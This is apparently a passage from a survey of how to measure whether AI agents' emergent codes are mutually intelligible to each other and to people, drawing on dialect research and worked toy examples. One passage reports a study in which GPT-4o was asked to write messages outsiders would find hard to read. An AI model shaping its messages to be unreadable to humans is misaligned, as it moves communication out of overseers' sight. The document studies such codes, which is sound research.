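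Large communities of language models show a different kind of divergence. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, analysed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that is divided into forums by topic. Across 42 forums, the average difference in word frequencies between pairs rose from 0.39 to 0.52 over 17 weeks, and the difference grew in 816 of the 861 pairs. New agents joined forums whose language already resembled theirs, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. Long-standing members did not become more alike in their writing.

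This matters for chains of communities because an agent that doesn't adapt can't bring its neighbours' codes closer together. But Li and colleagues measured word use, not comprehension. A forum about cryptocurrency and one about philosophy will use different words even if every agent could follow both. Testing whether the forums are becoming harder for outsiders to understand would require asking agents from one forum questions about posts from another.

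### Reading a continuum from a matrix

An intelligibility matrix shows a continuum most clearly if its rows and columns follow the order of the chain. The highest scores then lie along the diagonal, and scores fall towards the top-right and bottom-left corners, which compare the two ends of the chain. A tester can also plot each pair's score against the number of steps between its communities. Two invented chains of five communities serve as examples. For simplicity, each pair has the same score in both directions.

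| Steps apart | Pairs | Chain 1 | Chain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1–C2, C2–C3, C3–C4, C4–C5 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.80, 0.80 |
| 2 | C1–C3, C2–C4, C3–C5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.80 |
| 3 | C1–C4, C2–C5 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| 4 | C1–C5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Both chains average 0.50, but only the first is a continuum. The second consists of two blocks, C1–C2 and C3–C5, with poor understanding between them.

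The slope of a straight line through the ten points measures how much understanding is lost per step. It is −0.20 in chain 1 and −0.15 in chain 2. If every community had contact with every other, as in the control experiment of Graesser and colleagues, the slope would be close to zero. The two slopes are too similar to show that chain 2 is broken, but the weakest link, meaning the lowest score between neighbours, does show it. It is 0.70 in chain 1 and 0.30 in chain 2, where the break lies between C2 and C3. If scores differ by direction, the tester should use the lower one, because a message that has to travel both ways will fail wherever one direction fails.

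These two numbers also help with counting languages. In chain 2, any threshold between 0.30 and 0.80 gives two languages, with the boundary in the same place. In chain 1, Hammarström's method gives five languages at a threshold of 0.75, three at 0.60 and two at 0.40, and at the last two thresholds the boundaries can be drawn in several ways. A count is therefore informative for a broken chain, but for a continuum it mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

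Testers should plot each run separately before averaging. Suppose a chain of five communities splits into two blocks in each of four runs, at a different link each time, with scores of 0.80 within blocks and 0.10 between them. Averaged over the runs, neighbours score 0.625, communities two steps apart 0.45, those three steps apart 0.275, and the ends 0.10. The averages fall in a straight line, although no run contains a continuum. Graesser and colleagues' chain results are also averages, but a hidden split is unlikely there because it would have lowered the scores between neighbours, which were almost as high as those within communities.

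## Whether distance between codes can replace a comprehension test

A comprehension test needs listeners, and the study of 16 European languages used 13,566 of them. The number of pairs to test also grows roughly with the square of the number of varieties. Measuring the distance between two varieties requires only a list of words or messages from each. If distance predicted comprehension well enough, a researcher could compare two agent codes from their logs alone. Dialect researchers have checked how well distance predicts comprehension in human speech.

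### Two distances between varieties

Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. *Linguistic and paralinguistic determinants of intelligibility*, another chapter of Gooskens's book, applies it to the sounds of English *interest* and Swedish *intresse*:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
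| English | i | n | t | r | ə | s | – | t |
| Swedish | i | n | t | r | ɛ | s | ə | – |
| Operation | | | | | substitute | | insert | delete |

Three of the eight slots differ, so the distance is 3/8, or 37.5%. Replacing the final *t* with ə would give a smaller distance (two slots out of seven), but the method generally matches vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants, to prevent unlikely pairings. The phonetic distance between two varieties is the average over many pairs of cognates.

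Lexical distance is the percentage of words in one variety that have no cognate in the other. Cognates here include loanwords that both varieties share. In the chapter's example of six Dutch words, German has cognates for all of them. Swedish has none for *schaap* ("sheep") or *boom* ("tree"), so its lexical distance from Dutch is 2/6, or 33%.

### How well distance predicts comprehension

Gooskens, Heeringa and Beijering (2008), in *Phonetic and Lexical Predictors of Intelligibility*, tested 351 high-school pupils in Copenhagen on 17 Scandinavian varieties. Each pupil heard the six sentences of a fable, each in a different variety, and translated every word into standard Danish. As a check, some sentences were in standard Danish, and pupils got 99% of those words right.

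Pupils understood less as distance grew. Comprehension correlated at −0.86 with phonetic distance and at −0.64 with lexical distance. Squaring these correlations shows that phonetic distance accounts for 74% of the variation in comprehension between varieties and lexical distance for 41%. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance (p = .08). Most of the varieties differed from Danish in less than 5% of their vocabulary, which limited how much lexical distance could explain. Standard Swedish and Norwegian were closer to standard Danish than three dialects from Denmark were, and pupils also understood them better.

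Tang and van Heuven (2009), in *Mutual intelligibility of Chinese dialects experimentally tested*, had speakers of 15 dialects sort words into categories, such as plants or body parts, and translate one word in each of a set of sentences. The share of cognates correlated at 0.79 with word scores and 0.75 with sentence scores. A second measure, based on the complexity of the rules that convert one dialect's sounds into the other's, correlated at 0.77 with both. Together, the two measures correlated at 0.84 with word scores and 0.82 with sentence scores, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

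These correlations also hide large asymmetries, because Tang and van Heuven averaged the two directions for each pair of dialects. Guangzhou listeners correctly translated 90% of the test words in Beijing sentences, while Beijing listeners correctly translated 3% in Guangzhou sentences, so the average of 46.5% describes neither group. Beijing speech is very similar to Standard Mandarin, which people throughout China know from school and the media, and comparing word lists cannot show who has had that exposure.

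Levenshtein distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot express an asymmetry. Moberg, Gooskens and colleagues (2007) therefore tried conditional entropy in *Conditional Entropy Measures Intelligibility among Related Languages*. It measures how uncertain listeners remain about the matching sound in their own language after they hear the foreign one. Written Danish, for example, has only the vowel *e* in its grammatical endings, where Swedish has *e*, *a* or *o*. A Dane who meets any of the three knows that Danish has *e*, so the uncertainty is zero. A Swede who meets *e* has three options, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if all are equally likely. Across frequent words, the uncertainty was greater for Swedes hearing Danish than for Danes hearing Swedish, in line with the listening tests. But the study covers only three languages, and Moberg and colleagues conclude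 only that conditional entropy and intelligibility seem to be related.

Lexical and phonetic distance also predict comprehension across Europe. For 57 of the language pairs in the 16-language project, spoken cloze scores correlated at −0.76 with lexical distance and −0.66 with phonetic distance. Leaving out the combination of Czech and Slovak, which are very similar, weakens the phonetic correlation to −0.51. Distances calculated using 100 frequent nouns from outside the test predicted scores about as well as those based on the test texts, with correlations of −0.75 to −0.86 within the three families.

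A large distance predicts comprehension more reliably than a small one. When more than about 60% of words have no cognate, listeners understand hardly anything unless they have had some exposure to the other language. When the distance is small, comprehension scores range from low to high. Dutch *zoon* and German *Sohn* ("son") have the same phonetic transcription, so their distance is zero, but only 21% of the German children in the study of Dutch and German cognates recognised the Dutch word. Slight differences in how speakers of the two languages pronounce the sounds apparently misled them.

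### Why the results may not carry over to agents

Distance predicts comprehension among related varieties because they inherited similar forms for similar meanings. If a Swedish word resembles a Danish one, it probably means the same thing, so comparing forms also gives evidence about meanings. The exceptions are false friends, such as English *embarrassed* and Spanish *embarazada* ("pregnant"). These can do more harm than unknown words because listeners may not notice the misunderstanding.

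Codes from separate runs develop independently. They may use the same symbols because the designer supplied the same alphabet, but a message that occurs in both codes will usually mean something different in each. If both codes are one-to-one and cover the same n meanings, a shared message has only a 1/n chance of meaning the same thing in both.

If two codes share some history, however, edit distance might predict comprehension much as it does for dialects, though no one seems to have measured how well. Codes share history when a designer copies a trained agent and trains the two copies with different partners, since both copies keep whatever parts of the original code further training doesn't change. Communities that learned separately can also acquire common forms through contact, as in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*.

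Even then, small codes present a further problem: every possible message may be in use, in which case changing one symbol always produces a message with another meaning. Human languages leave most possible strings of sounds unused, so a slightly altered word often still resembles its counterpart more than any other word. Words are harder to recognise when many others differ from them by only one sound, as *scat*, *at*, *fat*, *cot* and *cab* differ from *cat*. *Elephant* has few or no such neighbours.

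### Two codes that mislead the measures

Three small codes for coloured shapes show how poorly distance between codes can substitute for a comprehension test. The receiver knows code P, while unfamiliar agents use codes Q and R.

| Item | Code P | Code Q | Code R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | eg | ad |
| Red square | ad | eh | ac |
| Blue circle | bc | fg | bd |
| Blue square | bd | fh | bc |

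Q is a pure relabelling of P. The two have no symbol in common, so the distance between them is 100% by any measure. A receiver that knows only P can only guess, and with these four items as candidates it would be right 25% of the time. But a key with four entries (e = a, f = b, g = c, h = d) would let it read the whole code. With ten colours and ten shapes, a key of 20 entries would be enough to read 100 messages.

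R uses the same messages as P but swaps the symbols for circle and square. The distance between their inventories, the sets of messages in use, is therefore zero, but P's receiver gets every item wrong. When it hears R's "ad" for a red circle, it chooses the red square. Its score after correction for guessing is (0 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = −0.33.

Comparing messages item by item is better, but R still appears closer to P than Q does, although the receiver does worse with R. The messages for a red circle, "ac" in P and "ad" in R, differ in one of their two symbols, as do the messages for the other three items, so the average distance between P and R is 50%.

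The conditional entropy used by Moberg and colleagues fails in another way. Each symbol of Q or R corresponds to exactly one symbol of P, so the entropy is zero for both. This correctly indicates that a short key exists, but the receiver doesn't have the key. Low entropy suggests that a code would be easy to translate or learn, but a receiver may still be unable to read it at first meeting.

### Measures of agreement between agents

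Several studies of emergent communication compare the messages different agents send for the same input. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, average the edit distance between two senders' messages over all objects and all pairs of senders, then subtract the result from 1 to get a synchronisation score. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) uses the share of identical messages and Jaccard similarity, which is the number of symbols two messages share divided by the number that occur in either. Jaccard similarity ignores order, so "ac" and "ca" count as the same message even if order matters in the code.

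The edit-distance measure needs a baseline. In Rita and colleagues' version, senders choose their messages at random from the options they have learned. A sender that uses several synonyms for one object would therefore have a distance above zero even when compared with itself. Measuring that distance first would provide a baseline, as testing native listeners does in a comprehension test.

These measures capture agreement between codes only on the sending side, but comprehension also depends on how the receiver interprets messages. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, some agents with reversed codes sent identical signals but could not understand each other. In one experiment by Toquebiau and colleagues, receivers understood senders that almost never chose the same symbol. A sender-to-sender distance would have mispredicted comprehension in both cases.

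A cruder method compares only how often agents use each symbol. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) trained pairs of agents to meet at a treasure, using four symbols. The partners' symbol frequencies differed by only 0.08 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zhang took as confirmation of high consistency between them. But two agents can use each symbol equally often for different purposes. P and R, for example, would have a divergence of zero if all items were equally common. The paper's figures also need caution, because it gives the symbols an entropy of 2.6 bits, when four symbols allow at most 2.

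Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured how far agents' messages were from English using perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to a language model. They used GPT-2, an older model. Messages became less like English over the rounds when agents were under time pressure and could discuss the results afterwards. Perplexity can show that a code has moved away from ordinary English, but not whether English speakers can still read it. An abbreviation may have high perplexity even when its meaning is obvious. A code made of normal English sentences with two words swapped could have low perplexity and still mislead every reader.

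### Measures of a single code's structure

Topographic similarity is the usual measure of whether a code is compositional. It is the correlation, across all pairs of items, between how different the items are and how different their messages are. In code P, a red circle and a red square differ in one property and their messages differ in one symbol, while a red circle and a blue square differ in both properties and both symbols. The number of differing symbols matches the number of differing properties in all six pairs, so P scores a perfect 1, as do Q and R. Because the score is calculated for each code separately, three codes that are unreadable to one another can all get a perfect score.

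Topographic similarity is not a reliable sign of successful communication either. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) reports that even untrained networks sent somewhat similar messages for similar objects, although the receiving networks did no better than chance at interpreting them. Similar inputs produced similar outputs without a shared code.

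Topographic similarity also does not identify which structure a code has. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) notes that a code with one symbol per property in a fixed order can get the same score as one that mixes insertions and deletions in free order. It also found no correlation between measures of compositionality and agents' ability to describe new combinations. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that improvements in agents' handling of new images did not coincide with higher topographic similarity.

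A probing classifier, or probe, is a separate program that learns to recover some fact about the situation from an agent's messages. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues used one to show that their agents' messages carried information about the positions of items. In Zhang's experiment, a probe identified the sender's situation from the learned code 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 100% for a code that Zhang had designed. The perfect score was expected because a fixed rule about the treasure's location determined each symbol in the designed code. The learned code may have conveyed other information that was useful to the agents but that the probe was not trained to recover.

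A probe learns from messages paired with the right answers, so it resembles a new listener who has had lessons. A high score therefore shows that a code contains the information, not that an untrained listener could extract it. A tester can compare codes by training a probe on one agent's messages and testing it on another's. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* did roughly this when its agents swapped roles. Such a transfer test is a functional test with a program as the listener.

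*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* describes automated rule detection, a method that looks for the parts of a message that go with each property. It groups one sender's messages by a property, such as colour, and finds the positions where the symbol is the same throughout a group. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in every group, since these can't distinguish the groups. In code P, it would find that "a" in first position means red, "b" means blue, and "c" and "d" in second position mean circle and square.

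The paper reports a test of the method on senders that described two shapes and their relative position. In one setting, seven of the ten positions in each message never changed. One combination of symbols in the other three meant that both shapes were filled in and different from each other, but it didn't indicate which was which. No symbol indicated the shapes' relative position. This can help someone investigating a low score, because no receiver could have recovered the relative position from those messages.

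On a second set of images, which showed people, animals and round objects, agents identified the right picture about 95% of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The rules for one sender linked a whole combination of symbols to a single value, such as skateboarding, and according to the paper, the method may not work well on such codes. The method also needs a person to list the properties in advance, so it can miss any they didn't think of.

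Like topographic similarity, ASRD analyses one sender at a time. A tester could compare the rules from two senders, which for P and R would reveal the swapped shapes. Comparing only the number of rules would not, since both codes have four. *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) generates an image from a message and compares it with the original, so it also assesses what one code conveys, not whether two codes agree.

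The results for the three small codes, assuming that all items are equally common, are as follows:

| Measure | P and Q | P and R | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages in both inventories | 0% | 100% | Agreement on forms alone |
| Average edit distance for the same item | 100% | 50% | Agreement between senders |
| Topographic similarity of each code | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Structure of one code |
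| Accuracy of a probe trained on each code | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | Information in one code |
| Rules that ASRD would find | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | Structure of one code |
| Accuracy of P's receiver with the other code | 25% | 0% | Comprehension |

### When a distance is enough

Distance is useful for screening when codes have a common origin or have been in contact, and when functional tests are expensive, which is most likely if the listeners are people. Thirty related communities form 870 ordered pairs, far too many to test with human volunteers. A researcher could calculate every distance, test some pairs at small, medium and large distances in both directions, and check how well distance predicts the scores. If the correlation is strong, the researcher can use the distances to help decide which of the remaining pairs to test. The distances should not replace the scores, because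 even a correlation of −0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation in scores unexplained.

A large distance between two codes is good evidence of poor comprehension if the listeners haven't learned the other code. Comprehension is still worth testing when the distance is small, because swapping one pair of symbols can ruin comprehension while barely changing the distance.

A comprehension test is necessary when the codes come from separate runs or have an unknown history, when agents may send and receive in different codes, or when it matters which of two agents understands the other. If the receiving agents are available, there is little reason to use a distance, because running them on the messages measures comprehension directly.

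A researcher who has only logs may have to rely on a distance between codes. The logs then need to record what the sender saw as well as what it sent. Otherwise the researcher can compare only the signal inventories, which would make P and R count as the same code.

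## How well people understand agents' codes

A person can take the receiver's place in a referential game without changing the game. The tester saves messages from a trained sender, shows each one to the person with the same candidates that the agent receiver saw, and asks the person to choose one. The chance level is the same for people and agents, so people's scores can be added to the intelligibility matrix as another column.

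A fair comparison tests people and agents on the same items, because some sets of candidates are harder to tell apart than others. It also needs a control condition in which people get plain descriptions in their own language. This control serves the same purpose as native listeners in a dialect test, because someone who can't find a flag from "white cross on red" won't find it from a code word. People tire, so a tester gets only a few dozen answers from each person, while an agent could give thousands.

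The tester also has to decide how to display the message. An agent's symbol is often just an entry in a list, such as number 37 out of 100, so the tester has to show it to people in some form, perhaps as a numeral or a made-up word. If the symbols are arbitrary, people who haven't been taught them can only guess, and there is no need to run the test. Human tests are informative only when the messages are connected to something people already know, and the published tests differ mainly in that connection.

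### English words in place of symbols

In an early test that used English, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016, *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*) trained a sender and a receiver by reward to tell two photographs apart with one of 100 symbols. The agents succeeded almost every time. To connect the symbols with English, the researchers had the sender spend half its training on a second task, naming the objects in photographs with 100 ordinary labels. Each symbol corresponded to one label, and the two tasks shared part of the network. When the target was an object that the sender had learned to name, it sent the matching symbol 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

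For the human test, the agents played with a new set of pictures, and the researchers picked 298 pairs in which the receiver had chosen correctly. Online workers saw both pictures and the English label for the sender's symbol, and chose the picture that seemed more related to the word. Each pair got ten answers, and 68% of all answers were right. Random guessing would get 50% right, so the score corrected for guessing is 0.36.

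Only 25 of the 298 pairs had a label that matched a word people had used to describe the pictures. The sender usually had to use a word for something it doesn't normally mean. All ten workers chose the right picture when it sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and eight of ten did when it sent "fence" for a patch of land.

But the workers read an English word rather than a bare symbol, so the 68% measures how much of the word's ordinary meaning the sender's use of it had kept. Having only two candidates also made the task easier. "Dolphin" may be enough to choose the sea over a building, but it would not identify one beach among ten. The researchers took about three pairs for every symbol, so rare symbols counted as much as common ones, and people might do better or worse on the messages of an ordinary game.

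### A ninth point on a labelled plot

Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, gave agents symbols that were points on a plane, so two symbols could be more or less alike. The agents learned where to put the points. The sender saw a photograph from one of ten classes, six animals and four vehicles, and the receiver had to choose between it and a photograph from another class. Random noise shifted each point slightly on its way to the receiver. A right choice scored 1, a wrong choice within the same group (a cat for a dog) scored 0.75, and confusing an animal with a vehicle scored 0. Agents can therefore score higher by putting the animals close together and the vehicles somewhere else, because noise will then mostly cause mistakes within a group.

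People saw a plot showing eight of the ten points, each labelled in English, and a ninth point in red without a label. They also saw two photographs, one from each of the two unlabelled classes, and had to decide which one the red point referred to. They were right 70% of the time, averaged over five training runs, compared with 50% by chance.

The labelled plot accounted for much of people's success. One of the two photographs always showed an animal and the other a vehicle. Suppose the missing classes are horse and truck, and the red point lies between "deer" and "dog". Anyone can see that the point probably means the horse, without having learned anything about horses in the code. People needed to know only whether the point belonged with the animals or the vehicles, and the reward had shaped the plane to show exactly that. If the groups were cleanly separated, a person could score 100%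 on this test and still be unable to tell the agents' points for horses from their points for cats.

The scores for the separate runs fit this reading. People scored 49% on one run, in which Tucker and colleagues found that the points for animals and vehicles had not separated, and between 70% and 79% on the other four. People scored 66% on a plot the researchers made from an English language model's numerical representations of the class names. The difference from the agents' plots could be due to chance (p = .073), so people read the agents' plots about as well as the one derived from English.

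It is less clear why people missed a quarter of the items even in the four good runs. The 253 online workers earned three cents for a task that took about a minute, and some may not have tried hard. A few easy control items, such as a red point with its label left on, would have shown how much of the error came from carelessness. Choosing between two animals would have been a harder test of the code itself. Either way, part of the workers' understanding came from the labels, from which they had just learned eight tenths of the code.

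### Sketches

People can understand a sketch without labels if it looks like what it stands for. Kim found the agents' sketches abstract but did not report testing them with human readers. Mihai and Hare (2021) ran such a test, using a similar game, in *Learning to Draw*.

The sender looks at a photograph and draws 20 straight black lines, and the receiver has to find the photograph among several. Both agents process images with the same pretrained image-recognition network. During training, the receiver's errors directly adjust the sender, so these agents do not learn from reward alone. The researchers trained some pairs only to win the game. For others, they added a penalty for poor resemblance, which grows with the difference between the network's representations of the photograph and the sketch.

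Six people then took the receiver's place. They saw 30 sketches from each of five versions of the game, chose from ten candidates for each sketch, and got no feedback. In the first three versions, the candidates were randomly selected photographs. In the last two, each candidate came from a different class, such as birds or ships.

| Candidates | Resemblance penalty | Lines | Agent receiver | People, right photograph | People, right class |
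|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 20 | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Random | Yes | 20 | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| Random | Yes | 50 | 100% | 37.2% | 47.8% |
| One per class | Yes | 20 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| One per class | Yes | 50 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% |

The first row is the clearest case of a code that works perfectly for its own agents and not at all for people, who scored 8.3%, no better than the 10% expected from guessing. The agents' scores all correspond to whole numbers of games out of 30 (93.3% is 28 of 30), which suggests that agents and people played the same 30 games, as a fair comparison requires.

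The 15.0% class accuracy in the first row is no sign of understanding, because blind guessing would score about 19%. When the candidates are a random selection from ten classes, a blind guess hits the target one time in ten, and about a tenth of the other guesses land on a photograph of the same class, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Mihai and Hare point out that people found the right class more often than the right photograph, even with the sketches in the first row, but the chance level is also higher for classes.

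With the resemblance penalty, people clearly understood something from the sketches, but they seem to have recognised mainly the class. Someone who always recognised the class and then guessed among its photographs would pick the right one about 65% of the time, because often the class has only one. When people chose the right class from a 20-line sketch, they had the right photograph 69% of the time (38.3/55.6). With 50 lines, they had it 78% of the time, so the extra lines may have helped them a little to identify the particular photograph.

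People did worst with the penalty when each candidate came from a different class and the sender had only 20 lines. They scored 23.9%, even though just one candidate came from the target's class. Mihai and Hare noticed that agents in such games draw all members of a class more alike, so the sketches become more like symbols. People may have scored poorly because they did not know the agents' symbol for, say, "bird", though the study did not test this explanation.

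The penalty reduced the agents' performance only slightly and raised people from guessing to a corrected score of 0.31. People still got only about a third as much from the sketches as the agent receiver did (0.283/0.833 = 0.34). The evidence is also narrow, because all the sketches in each version came from a single training run, and in the experiment by Tucker and colleagues people's scores differed by 30 points from one run to another.

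The result gives a reason to test people on Kim's sketches. If resemblance helps people, they should read sketches from a group of 256 agents better than sketches from a single agent, because the group's sketches look more like the images. Kim expects agents to need some further mechanism before people can read their drawings properly.

### Words that language models invent

Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, are trained on English before the game starts. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked such models to make up languages for a referential game with ten candidates. The human test used invented flags as candidates, so nobody could recognise one and name the country. OpenAI's GPT-4o was always the sender.

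In one condition, the sender described the target flag in five words of plain English. In another, the researchers asked it to invent a concise language for the ten flags in view and to describe the target in a single word. The sender first wrote a small dictionary, usually with about one entry per image. In one published example, "Rondak" meant a red background with a black-outlined circle, "Trihue" meant three stripes in light blue, yellow and orange, and "Blor" meant a yellow stripe with a red circle and a white triangle on blue. An English speaker can guess part of the meaning of "Trihue", and perhaps of "Rondak", but not of "Blor".

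Fifteen people acted as receivers. All had at least a bachelor's degree and reported good to excellent English. The researchers prepared 50 items for each condition, and each person answered ten of them, chosen at random. Four models did the same task. Neither the people nor the models saw the dictionary.

People scored 0.85 with plain descriptions, 0.43 with the invented words, and 0.31 when the researchers instead asked the sender for messages that outsiders would find hard to read. GPT-4o scored 0.97 with plain descriptions and 0.71 with the invented words.

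Models also did worse when they weren't told about the code. In the main experiments with the concise language, the researchers compared GPT-4o receivers that were told the sender was using an invented language with receivers that treated the messages as ordinary English. The uninformed receivers scored about 0.10 to 0.15 lower on flags and 0.30 to 0.40 lower on computer-generated scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders. Those scenes contain several objects that differ only in details such as colour and finish, and an outsider can infer very little from an invented word for one combination of those details.

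### Do models read these words better than people?

Carmeli and colleagues conclude that models can develop language variants that are "more interpretable to themselves than to humans". The scores support this when GPT-4o reads messages written by GPT-4o, but the study's results suggest that models in general don't have an advantage over people.

GPT-4o was also ahead with plain English, so part of its lead does not come from understanding the code better. One way to correct for this is to subtract chance (0.10) from both of a receiver's scores, then divide the invented-word result by the plain-description result. For people, this gives (0.43 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 0.44.

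| Receiver | Plain English, five words | Invented language, one word | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL and Llama 4 Maverick, averaged | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Pixtral | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| People | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

People kept almost exactly the same share as the models that had not written the code. Only the sender's own model type did better. Pixtral's raw scores were far below people's, but it also scored poorly with plain English, and the researchers suspect a technical fault in how they ran it.

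Differences between the models' vocabularies may explain this. Carmeli and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral describe the same real flags and compared how often each used each word, on a scale where 1 is identical. The similarity between models was 0.47 to 0.86 for plain English, but 0.10 or less for the concise languages. A different model, like a person, therefore has to work out what GPT-4o's invented words mean from whatever pieces of English they contain. Another copy of GPT-4o presumably makes up words in similar ways, so it can better guess what "Rondak" means.

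The gap between people and GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance. The 15 people's scores with invented words had a standard deviation of 0.18, so their average is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. GPT-4o's score of 0.71 is well outside that range, while the two middle models' scores of 0.47 and 0.48 are well inside it. However, the models played 300 rounds and people saw only 50 items per condition, and it is unclear from the study whether those 50 were among the 300. If the human items were harder, the measured gap would be larger than the real one.

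Because people's scores varied widely, Carmeli and colleagues also suggest that those with better strategies or more experience might do better. The scores in this condition are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. If all 15 people had had the same 43% chance of getting each item right, their scores on ten items would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.16.

Message length is a bigger problem. The plain descriptions had five words and the invented ones had one, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.43 combines the effects of a strange word and a short message. Length alone affects models' scores. In the main experiments, GPT-4o scored 0.94 on flags with up to five words of plain English and 0.78 with one. Testing people on one-word English descriptions would help to separate the two effects, but not completely, because GPT-4o made up a new word 46% of the time when it had to describe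 a flag in a single word, without being asked to invent a language. A tester could compare people's scores on those made-up words with their scores on the ordinary ones.

These results also come from old models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much more capable. They would probably recognise the flags more reliably under every condition, but we can't infer from this how much of a code they would keep, or whether they would still read their own inventions best.

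None of these codes developed through reward, either. The models wrote their dictionaries in response to a prompt and started again with each new set of images. When the researchers tried to get the models to improve a language over successive rounds, they measured no gain. The pairs in *GlossoGen* did shorten their messages over many rounds, and a newcomer might find the results harder to read than a newly invented word like "Trihue". A code that starts from arbitrary symbols would not even contain pieces of English. For such codes, the 8.3% in the sketching experiment is probably a better guide to how well people would do than the 43% here.

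### Can people tell whether they have understood?

Asking people how well they understand an agent's messages would take much less work than testing their understanding. Europeans' ratings of how well they understood related languages correlated closely with their cloze scores, but many of them already knew those languages. Someone seeing an agent's code for the first time can base a rating only on their impression of the messages.

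That impression is probably most reliable when a message does not resemble anything recognizable. Mihai and Hare timed people, who were slowest with the sketches from agents trained only to win. They mostly spent between one and two and a half minutes on each, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong.

Messages that look familiar are more misleading. Carmeli and colleagues describe a game in which GPT-4o's dictionary defined "Redcross" as a red background with a white cross, and the target was the Swiss flag. A copy of GPT-4o without the dictionary reasoned that the word probably referred to a red cross and chose a different flag. A person could easily make the same mistake and feel quite sure of the answer. "Redcross" is a false friend, like the Spanish *embarazada* ("pregnant") for an English speaker. If a code had many such words, people might rate it as easy to understand but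 score below chance.

Another problem with researchers' own impressions is that the researchers usually know the answer. In *Learning to Draw*, the sketches appear beside the photographs they came from, and it is easier to see a likeness there than to find one photograph among ten. Mihai and Hare conclude that the resemblance penalty can make messages "directly interpretable by humans", but the people in their study found the right photograph less than 40% of the time. Researchers could also underestimate how well people understand a code. A drawing of a 7 may look like a tangle of lines but still let people rule out most of the other digits, so people might do better with Kim's sketches than their appearance suggests.

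None of these four human tests reports how well people thought they had understood. The tester could measure this by adding one question after each choice, asking how likely the person thinks it is that they were right. If people say 60% on average but get 30% right, their ratings can't replace a test of understanding. The tester should also include some messages that belong to other items. People who feel as sure about those as about the correctly matched messages are not responding to what the messages mean.

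## What exposure, teaching and translation add

The people in the human tests had never encountered the agent's code before and had no lessons in it. Someone who works with agents every day would see thousands of messages and what the agents did in response, and might also have a glossary or an automatic translator. The test scores do not measure how much any of this would help.

### Inherent and acquired intelligibility

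People's understanding of a related language is usually partly inherent, resting on its similarity to their own, and partly acquired through earlier exposure.

Gooskens and van Heuven (2020), in *How well can intelligibility of closely related languages in Europe be predicted*, tried to separate the effects of exposure and linguistic distance. They used the spoken cloze scores of 1,833 listeners from the 16-language project. The listeners had also rated how often they had encountered the test language over the past five years in six situations, such as watching television, reading and talking to speakers, from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). Across the 70 language pairs, comprehension correlated with average exposure at 0.90 and with lexical distance at −0.38. Exposure alone accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and adding lexical and phonetic distance raised this to 88%.

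They then repeated the analysis with the 1,307 listeners who had not learned the test language at school and whose average exposure was below 2. This left 61 pairs with enough listeners. Among the Germanic languages, the correlation between comprehension and lexical distance went from −0.21 to −0.95. English probably explains much of the change, because its vocabulary is unlike that of the other Germanic languages, but Danes, Swedes, Germans and Dutch people learn it at school and understood it best.

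Gooskens, van Heuven and colleagues (2017), in *Mutual intelligibility between closely related languages in Europe*, give the scores of both groups for each pair. Some of the differences are large:

| Listeners | Language heard | All listeners | Listeners with minimal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | French | 46.3% | 18.6% |
| Swedish | German | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| English | German | 27.7% | 9.5% |
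| Danish | Swedish | 56.7% | 43.8% |
| Italian | Spanish | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| German | Dutch | 31.1% | 25.5% |

Guessing among twelve words gives about 8%, so English listeners with minimal exposure understood almost no German. Italians with minimal exposure to Spanish still understood over half of what was tested. The figures for all listeners include those with minimal exposure, so the gap between listeners with and without exposure is wider than the table shows.

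The correlation of 0.90 does not show that exposure causes all of this understanding, since people may watch television in a language because they can already follow it. Exposure also correlates with similarity, at least among the Slavic languages, where people had encountered languages close to their own more often than distant ones. Short courses give more direct evidence. Gooskens and van Heuven cite a study by Golubović (2016) in which four and a half hours of Croatian lessons considerably improved Czech listeners' understanding. In an earlier study by Hedquist (1985), ten hours on the differences between Dutch and Swedish did the same for Dutch students.

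Even among listeners with minimal exposure, Romanians understood the other Romance languages much better than linguistic distance predicted, probably because most had learned French at school and many watched subtitled Spanish and Italian television. Testers can therefore mistake the effect of knowing a third language for inherent intelligibility. The same could happen with agents if a receiver has trained on a code related to the one under test, so a tester should check the receiver's training history as well as whether it has interacted with the sender.

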